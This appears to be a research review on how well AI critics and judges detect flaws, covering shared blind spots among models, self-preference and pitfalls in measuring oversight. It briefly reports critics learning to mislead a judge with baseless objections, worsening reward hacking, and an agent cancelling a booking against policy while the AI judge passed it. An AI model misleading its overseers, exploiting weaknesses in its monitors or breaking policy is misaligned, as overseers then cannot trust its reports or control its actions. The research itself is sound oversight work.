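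An existing critic may not be enough for this kind of training. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results no better than the judge alone. In a separate test, a critic trained with the answer key became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from.

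The evidence that critics improve training is promising but limited. The experiment compared only three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is. The researchers also used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and devoted only half of each batch to the solver, so some of the decline with the judge alone could come from faster training, not from the lack of a critic. In a similar experiment with other models and easier maths, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss, the solver also became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse because the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections.

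## How often do AI critics find the real flaw, and do they share blind spots?

On long solutions with known errors, the best models of 2025 correctly identified the error about 70 to 87% of the time in most subjects. Studies from late 2026 tested models on experiment designs, clinical actions and customer service, and found that a model can identify a flaw and still approve the work. Different models also tend to miss the same flaws, so adding a second critic helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated.

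### Rejecting a flawed answer and naming its flaw

FindTheFlaws, the collection in which Recchia and colleagues score a model's verdict separately from the error it names, consists of five datasets.

Two of these datasets contain natural errors. In the medical dataset, GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the answer key, and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. The other dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to 113 questions, and experts checked every sentence. A sentence counted as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it.

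The remaining three contain inserted errors. GPT-4 put mistakes into expert solutions to problems about mathematical and scientific theorems, and the researchers corrected its work. It also drafted misleading solutions to graduate-level science questions. Experts, most with PhDs, modified 165 of these 198 drafts, aiming for errors that would deceive a non-expert with web access. For code, GPT-4 added bugs to working programs and wrote arguments for and against each program. Test cases confirmed the bugs, and programmers reviewed the arguments.

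The table shows how often the best model named the error that the experts had identified.

| Material | Best model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80% | 34% |
| Science solutions | 69% | 79%* |
| Theorem problems | 87% | 91%* |
| Arguments with the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
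| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The baselines are human experts, except for the two with asterisks. For those two, OpenAI's o3 described the first error after seeing the correct solution beside the flawed one. Even with this help, it agreed with the experts on only 79% of the science solutions, so some of the apparent misses are probably disagreements about which step counts as the first error. The clinicians' low score is also hard to interpret, because doctors chose the official answer to these questions only 51 to 59% of the time, and one doctor's account of an error would often differ from another's.

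The task in the fifth row is the closest to checking another critic's work, because the model has to notice that a correct verdict is supported by a false explanation. Both models and programmers often missed the false explanation.

The extended version of the study includes results for older models, which show how much information a verdict can leave out. The figures below are for the science solutions, half of which were flawed.

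| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Right error named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly every flawed solution but named the right error in only about half of them. It also rejected most of the correct solutions. A judge who read its critiques would have seen many hallucinated flaws. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to match the errors Sonnet named with those the experts found, and they warn that this model may have favoured some styles of explanation.

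### A flaw in the design of an experiment

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether newer models can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one, a task that matters for AI research. They had language models reconstruct experiment proposals from published machine learning papers, then plan one flaw for each proposal and edit it in. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. In the most common kind of flaw, something else changes along with the factor under test. For example, a comparison of two training methods might give one of them more data.

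The models saw the original and the altered proposal together and had to choose the sounder one. Each of the 1,858 pairs appeared in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

Order had a large effect on some models. If a is a model's accuracy averaged over the two orders, and b is the share of pairs it gets right in both, then the share of pairs on which it changes its choice is

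2 × (a − b).

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average accuracy of about 66% but was right in both orders only 43% of the time, so swapping the order changed its choice on about 46% of pairs. The two strongest models changed their choice on roughly one pair in six. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first.

Ebadian and colleagues examined pairs for which a model chose the correct design in one order but the flawed design when the order was reversed. The correct choices were rarely lucky guesses. Another model read the explanations for them and found that Opus 4.6 had named the planted flaw in 92% and the small model Haiku 4.5 in 76%.

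The explanations for wrong choices suggest why. One model wrote that a design leaked information it should have withheld, but chose that design because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others accepted a flawed step because it was common practice, or repeated the proposal's justification. In one pair, a model criticised leaving certain failures out of the results when the original came first, but praised the omission when the original came second. A model can evidently recognise a flaw without giving it enough weight, and a judge who sees only the verdict would then not learn of the flaw.

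On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when they were told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they were told what kind. But the hint was always true in this test. A critic that gets the same hint about a sound answer might invent a flaw to fit it.

In ordinary use, a critic usually sees one answer and has no correct version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues asked models to score each proposal separately from 0 to 100, every model did worse. Opus 5 scored the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

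Some of the models' apparent failures came from faulty test pairs. Reviewers with graduate training in computer science or machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from this sample that 86% of all pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Of the 79 reviewed pairs that all three leading models got wrong, reviewers found no clear flaw in 27. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for models, which lowered the scores. But real proposals may be harder to judge than the test pairs, because they can have several weaknesses at once and don't come with a sound version for comparison.

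### Errors that leave the final answer unchanged

An AI agent can make a dangerous mistake and still reach a correct-looking result. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied agents that look up patients and place orders in a simulated health record. In one faulty run, the agent orders a medicine without the laboratory check that should come first, yet gives the same final answer as in the correct run.

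Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on 162 tasks and made 416 copies, each with one inserted error. The errors included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a laboratory value that contradicted the record. Six open-weight models then judged the runs one at a time. They gave verdicts rather than critiques for others to use, but a critic would have to detect the same errors.

A judge that flagged everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri measured how much more often judges flagged the faulty copy than the correct original. The first two columns of results give this difference in percentage points.

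| What the judge saw | Errors that left the answer unchanged | Errors that changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| The same, plus replies from the record | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The result for unchanged answers in the first row had to be near zero, because the judge saw identical text for both runs. More surprisingly, judges also could not detect the errors that did change the answer. They had no record to check the answer against, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs. Access to the record made the largest difference. Seeing the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported laboratory values by 18 points.

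When judges could see everything, they were good at spotting wrong patients, doses, units and codes, where the difference was 83 to 93 points. Misreported values were the hardest to spot, with a difference of 45 points. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts on runs with misreported values. In nine, the judge had acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but dismissed the flaw, as some judges did in Tampered ML.

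MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general model of the same size, and it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that every other judge caught. All these judges are fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better. The errors were also isolated and inserted by rule, and Ghafouri had to script most of the medication runs because the agents produced few usable ones.

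### Natural errors in customer service

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) looked at errors that agents made on their own. The agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, served simulated airline and retail customers in a benchmark called tau2-bench. After each of 2,160 conversations, the benchmark compared the company's database with the state it should have been in. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, instead read the conversation and a log of the agent's actions, with long entries shortened.

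The benchmark's own scoring marked 1,007 conversations as failures, but the AI judge passed 929 of them (92.3%). In one of those 929, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely.

To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. The table shows the share of conversations on which each method agreed with these labels, weighted to represent the full set.

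| Method | Task | Policy | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| AI judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The AI judge did little better than a judge that approved everything. On policy, no method beat answering "compliant" every time, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two people also found policy hard to judge, agreeing on only 65% of conversations at first and 74% after a meeting to settle the criteria. The poor policy results may therefore be due as much to unclear labels as to weak judges.

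The evidence on forbidden changes is clearer. The labelled set contained 11 conversations in which an agent changed the database when it should not have, and the AI judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. When given the full conversation instead of a shortened one, it still passed at least 10. The simple rule in the table, which checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened, caught all 11. That result was guaranteed, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for it. The rule also needs the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change.

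Without the policy document, a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change and failed 11 of the 55 in which the agent had done everything right. Adding the document made the judge stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 good conversations.

### Does a critic repeat its own verdicts?

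A judge can be very consistent and often wrong. In Im's study, the AI judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Even the first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judge passed about 95.6% of conversations. Two judges that passed this share at random would agree with each other

0.956² + 0.044² ≈ 91.6%

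of the time. Ghafouri's judges, who approved far fewer runs, agreed with themselves in 93.4% of repeated cases.

Asking a critic the same question again therefore reveals its inconsistent errors but not the ones it makes every time. Changing the order or the information is a stronger test. Ebadian and colleagues found that even when models chose correctly in both orders, several reasoned for longer and were less confident when the sound proposal came second.

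The effect of changing a judge's instructions depends on what is changed. Ghafouri's judges received a general request, a request to check each step, or a clinical safety checklist. When the judges saw the same evidence, the choice of instructions changed error detection by at most 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was moderately lenient without the policy document but rejected most good work when it was added to the prompt. A developer who tested that judge with one prompt would learn little about how it behaves with the other.

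### Do models go easy on their own answers?

Self-critique relies on a model judging its own work fairly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng distinguished self-preference, where a model favours its own texts over those of people and other models, from self-recognition, where it can tell which texts are its own. A model could show either one without the other. For instance, it might prefer its own answers for their style without identifying them as its own.

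Self-preference is reasonable when the model's answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a model favours its own answer although it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, and models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. Harmful self-preference was most common on questions that the model had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer bad answers, but when they did, they favoured those answers more strongly. Models showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

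For self-critique, this is an awkward pattern, because the critic is least reliable on the answers that most need criticism.

Apparent favouritism can have other causes. The share of errors that Ghafouri's judges caught was 10 percentage points lower in runs by agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the types of error.

Using a critic from another developer does not fully solve the problem either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour other models that make mistakes like their own. Their measure of similarity builds on the formula

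(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

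The researchers then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

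Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce the same result, though. A judge that gets the same fact wrong as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct, even if it has no preference for that model.

### Mistakes that different models share

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Part of this similarity may come from the questions, since those that strong models still get wrong may have wrong options that are nearly right.

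*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether AI judges on a panel tend to make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39.

A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

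k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People usually don't know in advance which judge is best, so using a panel could still be safer than choosing one judge at random.

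All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But item difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained little of the shortfall.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found weaker correlations on a task closer to criticism, choosing the better of two model answers. Ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Models from the same family were clearly more alike than other models on only some of the data. Two copies of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. A different model is therefore a better second critic than a retrained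 copy, but it is still far from independent.

### What a second critic adds

Suppose each of two critics misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If each misses a share q, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q).

With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 22%. The table shows the formula's results for the correlations in these studies.

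| Correlation | Flaws that both critics miss | Extra flaws found by the second critic, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.2 (judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 13% | 17 |
| 0.4 (judges in Kohli) | 17% | 13 |
| 0.6 (Sonnet and Gemini in Shi and colleagues) | 22% | 8 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

These are rough estimates because the studies counted all errors, including wrongly rejected answers, and not critics' misses alone. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between people and a model was only 0.41, so an equally accurate person would be a better second reviewer than another model.

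The second critic also adds false alarms. Suppose each critic flags 10% of sound answers, and the judge rejects any answer that either critic flags. The pair then rejects 19% of sound answers if their errors are independent, and 13.6% if the correlation is 0.6. A high correlation reduces the extra flaws caught and the extra false alarms by the same proportion. With these figures, adding the second critic raises the judge's accuracy only if more than 30% of answers are flawed, whatever the correlation. If missing a flaw is much worse than rejecting a sound answer, a second critic could still be worth adding when flaws are rarer.

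Majority voting can lower the detection rate for flaws that most critics miss, because the one or two judges who notice a problem are outvoted. In Ghafouri's study, individual judges flagged 49% of the misreported laboratory values on average, but a majority of the six judges flagged only 35%. Across all types of error, the difference between faulty and correct runs was 81 points for the best single judge and only slightly higher, about 85, for the six combined.

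Adding a different kind of check helped more. Ghafouri also wrote a program that tested each run against fixed rules. It caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong clinical codes, all of which a majority of the judges caught. The program found 71% of all the errors and the majority of judges found 87%, but together they found 97%. The test favored the program because several of the program's rules directly matched the inserted errors. Ghafouri had also used the program to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on them.

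## Which measurement mistakes make critics look better or worse than they are?

Small decisions about what to count, whom to compare or which answers to keep can distort the results of an experiment on critics. Some make the critic look better than it is, some hide a real benefit, and several can do either.

### Counting flaws or preferences instead of verdicts

Asking raters which critique they prefer, or counting the flaws that people list, is easier than measuring verdict accuracy, but both measures tend to make critics look better than they are. Raters may prefer a critique for its style, and people list more flaws whenever they copy the critic's suggestions, even if they would have rejected the same answers without them.

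Longer critiques also have an advantage when researchers check whether a critique mentions a known bug. If each comment has a 20% chance of naming the bug, a critique with two comments names it 36% of the time and one with four names it 59% of the time, even though the comments are no better. This could inflate CriticGPT's lead over contractors, who wrote fewer comments when they worked without a model.

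Comparing critiques of the same length is fairer, as is plotting bugs found against false claims at several lengths, which McAleese's team did. But the only way to tell whether a critic improves people's verdicts is to have them accept or reject answers that the experimenters know to be right or wrong.

### Averages that hide harm

Reporting only average verdict accuracy can also mislead. If critiques correct ten verdicts in a hundred and make ten others wrong, the average stays the same, just as it would if everyone ignored the critiques. In the study by Shi and colleagues, average accuracy barely changed while people became worse at correcting the model.

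Researchers can avoid this by counting the changes in each direction, or by reporting accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If they split the items, they should use the same model's answers to do so in every arm, because otherwise a difference between two models could look like an effect of the help.

An average over several tasks also depends on how many items come from each. The overall figures in Shi and colleagues count every item equally, so 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge make up 31% of the result, while 106 records of agents that might be sabotaging their work make up less than 3%. Help that made people 5 points better on the cultural questions and 20 points worse at spotting sabotage would raise the overall average by a point. Separate results for each task would show the drop in spotting sabotage.

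### Leaving out the AI on its own

If a study only compares people who have a critic with people who don't, pairing a person with a critic can look useful even when the person adds nothing. Such a study lacks two comparisons, the AI alone and a person who simply defers to it. The debate experiments with human judges had a related gap, since none of them tested open consultancy.

Researchers can measure simple deference without extra participants by scoring the AI's own verdict on each item. If the critic writes comments but gives no verdict, they can use a rule fixed on other items, such as rejecting an answer when the critic calls a flaw severe. Another comparison that needs no participants is a rule that always gives the same verdict. On policy compliance, none of the methods Im tested beat that rule.

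The unassisted arm can also be faulty. If people in it consult a search engine or a chatbot, the experimenters' own assistant will look less useful than it is. Shi and colleagues told people who judged robot tasks not to use outside help. The other instructions they inspected did not explicitly say whether people could search the web, and nobody knows how many did.

### Errors that suit the test

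The choice of inserted errors can favour one critic over another. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs that a critic would miss. That critic was ChatGPT for much of the training data and an early version of CriticGPT for much of the rest.

This kind of selection makes the critic used for selecting look worse than its rivals. Suppose critics A and B each find 70 of 100 bugs. Both miss the same 15, and each misses another 15 that the other finds. If the experimenters keep only the 30 bugs that A misses, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. The selection rule for CriticGPT was milder, but it biases results in the same direction. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting errors without using any critic they intend to test.

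Inserted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Ghafouri inserted eight kinds of error into medical agents' work, then ran a rule-based checker on 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark had passed. It flagged nine. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. A judge's average over eight kinds of inserted error is a poor guide to how it would handle this one. (The checker can find only errors that its rules cover, so the runs may have contained others.)

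It helps to report results for natural and inserted errors separately. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields or adding a zero to the end of a decimal. If a judge flags these more often than untouched runs, it may be reacting to traces of editing rather than errors. The judges showed little sign of this. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors, which might resemble a model's ordinary mistakes more closely than bugs written by people do.

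### Forgetting how rare flaws are

Experimenters usually include many flawed answers, because a test with only a few would reveal little about recall. This makes a critic's warnings look more trustworthy than they would be in everyday use. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and s is the share of answers that are flawed, then

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s)).

Take a critic with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and give it 1,000 answers.

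| Share of answers with a flaw | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The critic is equally good in every row, but a person who followed its warnings in the second row would reject almost five sound answers for every flawed one.

Ghafouri tested judges mostly on faulty runs, but also calculated how often their warnings would be correct if errors were rarer. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, the figure would be 63%.

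Which judge is preferable can also depend on how rare errors are. In the same study, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the errors and flagged 14% of the correct runs, while the smaller gpt-oss 20B caught 71% and flagged 1%. If only one run in a hundred were faulty, about 6% of the runs flagged by the larger model would actually be faulty, compared with about 42% of those flagged by the smaller model.

But a 1% false-alarm rate on 193 correct runs is only about two false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%, which would put the smaller model's precision between about 85% and 16%. Testing a critic for settings where flaws are rare therefore requires a large number of correct answers. Researchers should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately so readers can calculate precision for their own setting.

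### Unequal panels

Many studies count the most common answer among several people as the human verdict. An arm with more people per question then usually gets better verdicts for that reason alone. If raters are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p),

which covers the cases where all three are right and where exactly two are. For raters who are each 60% accurate, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 65%. For a panel of seven, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven are right add up to 0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028, or 71%.

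Shi and colleagues collected some ratings before they built their rating platform. These ratings had no label for the type of help, so the system counted them as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, this gave the unassisted arm 7.26 ratings per question, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted arms. The larger panels made the unassisted arm look stronger and reversed the apparent effect of assistance.

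The imbalance can hide a substantial benefit. Three assisted raters would each have to be 64.4% accurate for their panel to match a panel of seven unassisted raters who are each 60% accurate. Help that made every rater four percentage points more accurate would therefore look slightly harmful.

The bias reverses on questions that mislead most people. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time, and that of seven raters is right 29% of the time. Panel size matters less in both cases when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

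Shi's team set the older ratings aside and aimed for three ratings per question in every arm. Another solution is to draw three ratings at random from each larger panel. Researchers should also report individual accuracy, because voting can change the result even when the panels are the same size. On the cultural questions, subtasks with answers filled in by the model raised individual accuracy from 60.2% to 68.9%, but three-person panel accuracy only from 71.0% to 72.8%. Voting had probably already removed many of the mistakes that the help would have prevented.

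### Answers that disappear from one arm

A bug in the program that read people's answers also affected the cultural questions. Each question asked for four true-or-false judgements, and the program accepted only those written as a number, a colon and a verdict. It silently dropped answers such as "1. TRUE" or a plain list of verdicts. People with assistance used a form that enforced the right format, while unassisted people could type freely, so the program lost 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of the ratings from people who worked with subtasks.

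If the losses had been random, only 41% of the unassisted panels would have kept all three members. Shi and colleagues conclude that this fault accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on these questions. A more tolerant program recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 ratings. Another 286 answers listed only the statements the person thought true, and the team counted the unlisted statements as false.

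Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have created a different bias. An arm with a true accuracy of 70% would have scored about 52% if a quarter of its answers were unreadable. Researchers face the same choice when a model refuses to answer. In the test of experiment designs by Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the pairs it answered. If the pairs it declined count as failures, Fable 5's score drops to 73.4%, below Opus 5's.

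A program can also misread an answer without losing it. Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, but many gave a high number along with a verdict of "safe", apparently to express confidence in that verdict. These numbers contradicted the verdicts when read literally, so Ghafouri adjusted the numbers to match. The best protection is to use the same answer format in every arm and to check how many answers each arm has lost before comparing scores.

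### An AI marker and a disputed answer key

In FindTheFlaws, a Claude model marked the critiques by comparing them with the experts' findings, and some of the critics were also Claude models. Recchia and colleagues call the marker Claude 3.5 Sonnet but give the version number of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both were also critics in the test, so one of them must have marked its own critiques. This could favour Claude models, although the study does not measure by how much.

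The marking could also be too strict. When several experts had described the error in a medical answer, the marker used only the main expert's description. A critic could therefore lose credit even if it named a real flaw that another expert had described.

If researchers know how often the marker is wrong, they can correct for it. Let h be the share of true matches that the marker accepts, and f the share of mismatches that it wrongly accepts. If the critic really names the right flaw in a share t of cases, the measured share is

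m = h × t + f × (1 − t),

and solving for t gives

t = (m − f) / (h − f).

This formula goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it along with a matching confidence interval.

Suppose the marker accepts 90% of true matches and 15% of mismatches. A critic that names the right flaw 40% of the time then scores 45%, and one that names it 80% of the time scores 75%. The weaker critic's score is too high and the stronger critic's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI systems that label posts as breaking a platform's rules. The system reports too many violations when the true rate is below a certain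 level, and too few when it is above that level.

To estimate h and f, people have to mark a sample of the critiques by hand. They should draw it at random from the critiques in the study, because error rates from a sample chosen for convenience may not apply. The sample also has to be large enough: with 50 matches and 50 mismatches, the uncertainty in h and f alone would add about 9 points either way to the estimate for the stronger critic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores and their confidence intervals can become unstable with small samples.

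A poor marker makes this worse, because the formula divides by h − f. If the marker accepts 60% of true matches and 40% of mismatches, a one-point error in the measured score becomes a five-point error in the corrected one. If the marker is more lenient with one critic's style, each critic needs its own values of h and f.

The answer key may contain errors too. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets if at least 90% of the labels were correct. Suppose that 10% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, regardless of whether the model is right. If the model is really right 65% of the time, 17% of its apparent mistakes are correct answers. If it is right 90% of the time, half of them are. People who agreed with these correct answers would seem to have accepted bad advice, so a faulty key can make over-reliance look worse as models improve.

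Bad work can also match the answer key. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8 to 17% of agents' changes to the database broke company policy even though the final database matched the key. Experts should recheck a random sample of items as well as those on which the judge and the key disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements can correct the key in the judge's favour, but it can't find errors that both share.

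### Fewer independent observations than there seem to be

The legal part of FindTheFlaws contains 522 sentences, but they come from 40 solutions to only ten questions. If a critic misunderstands one question, it may misjudge many of the sentences about it. By the same formula as for panels of AI judges, the number of independent observations among n, in groups of g with a correlation of ρ, is roughly

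n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 522 sentences only as informative as about 147 independent ones. Ignoring this makes chance differences look reliable, though it doesn't favour either side on average. Recchia and colleagues avoid the mistake by resampling whole questions at random many times, recalculating the result each time, and using the spread of results to measure uncertainty.

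The same problem arises when a few people supply many ratings. In Shi and colleagues, 11 unassisted people gave at least 1,920 ratings on the 640 robot tasks, or about 175 each. If ten of them were right 83% of the time and one guessed, the average would drop by three points. The team therefore resampled both people and items when measuring individual accuracy. Resampling people matters most when there are few raters, because who took part can affect the result as much as which items they rated.

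A study with too few participants can easily miss a real benefit. Researchers need about 1,250 independent judgements in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, and about 290 for an improvement from 70% to 80%. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size, because only a large difference would have reached significance. Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what size of effect would matter and collecting enough data to detect it.

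Error bars can also make a result look more precise than it is. For CriticGPT's 63% win rate against people on natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues give an interval of 60.5 to 65.1%. This is a 69% interval, and the more usual 95% interval would run from about 58 to 67%. The results table in Recchia and colleagues seems to contain a misprint. For arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason, it gives the best model's score as 40% but the interval as 74 to 87%. The interval for medical answers is identical, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

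Choosing the best of many methods by their scores on the test data inflates the chosen method's score. Suppose that 20 methods are all really 70% accurate, and researchers test each on 400 items. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 74% on average, by luck. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when the methods make similar mistakes on the same items. Shi's team and Jain's team both made some choices this way, using the same items they used to measure the gain. It is safer to choose the method on one set of items and report its score on another.

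Testing many differences at once has a similar effect. In one analysis, Shi and colleagues made 32 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests. If there were no real differences, one or two would look significant by chance. Fourteen did, so most of them probably reflect real differences, but any single one could be due to chance. Researchers can also choose a favourable result by leaving out datasets after collection has begun. Shi's team withdrew two datasets and disclosed their reasons so that readers could judge the decision.

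### Ignoring time and cost

A critic can look helpful because it makes people spend longer on each answer. Suppose people are right 70% of the time after ten minutes alone and 75% after fifteen minutes with a critic. The critic seems to add five percentage points, but the same thirty minutes of total work could come from three people without the critic or two people with it. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of the three unassisted people is right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for two assisted people who settle disagreements by tossing a coin.

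A study that doesn't measure time can also miss the time a critic saves. Shi and colleagues recorded how long each item took and found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

The cost of running the critic also affects the comparison. CriticGPT's search may be cheap compared with a contractor's time but expensive as an automatic check on every answer. The fairest comparison gives each arm the same total budget for people and computing. McAleese and colleagues add that few long-term studies have examined how such systems affect contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model.

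### Treating old percentages as current

Experiments with people take months, and the models may be out of date by the time the results are published. Old results can understate how useful critics are now, because newer critics find more errors, or overstate it, because newer models may make fewer mistakes that are easy to point out. When Shi and colleagues looked for difficult tests in 2026, they rejected one on reward hacking because a trial model already scored 96%.

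Even recent findings may not carry over to new tasks. Shi's team found this when it used patterns from Xu's study, published earlier the same year, to choose between people and a model.

Researchers should report the exact version of every model and the test dates. To test a new critic, they can often reuse the old answers and the verdicts of people who worked without a critic. But they need new verdicts from people who have read the new critic's comments, because better or more persuasive comments may change how people respond.

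### Questions to ask about a new study

- Did the judges accept or reject answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong?
- How many verdicts changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong?
- How accurate was the AI alone, and how accurate would a person have been who always followed it?
- Where did the errors come from, and did anyone select them using one of the critics in the test?
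- What were the recall and the false-alarm rate, and how common are flaws where people will use the critic?
- Did every arm have the same number of ratings per question, and how many answers did each arm lose?
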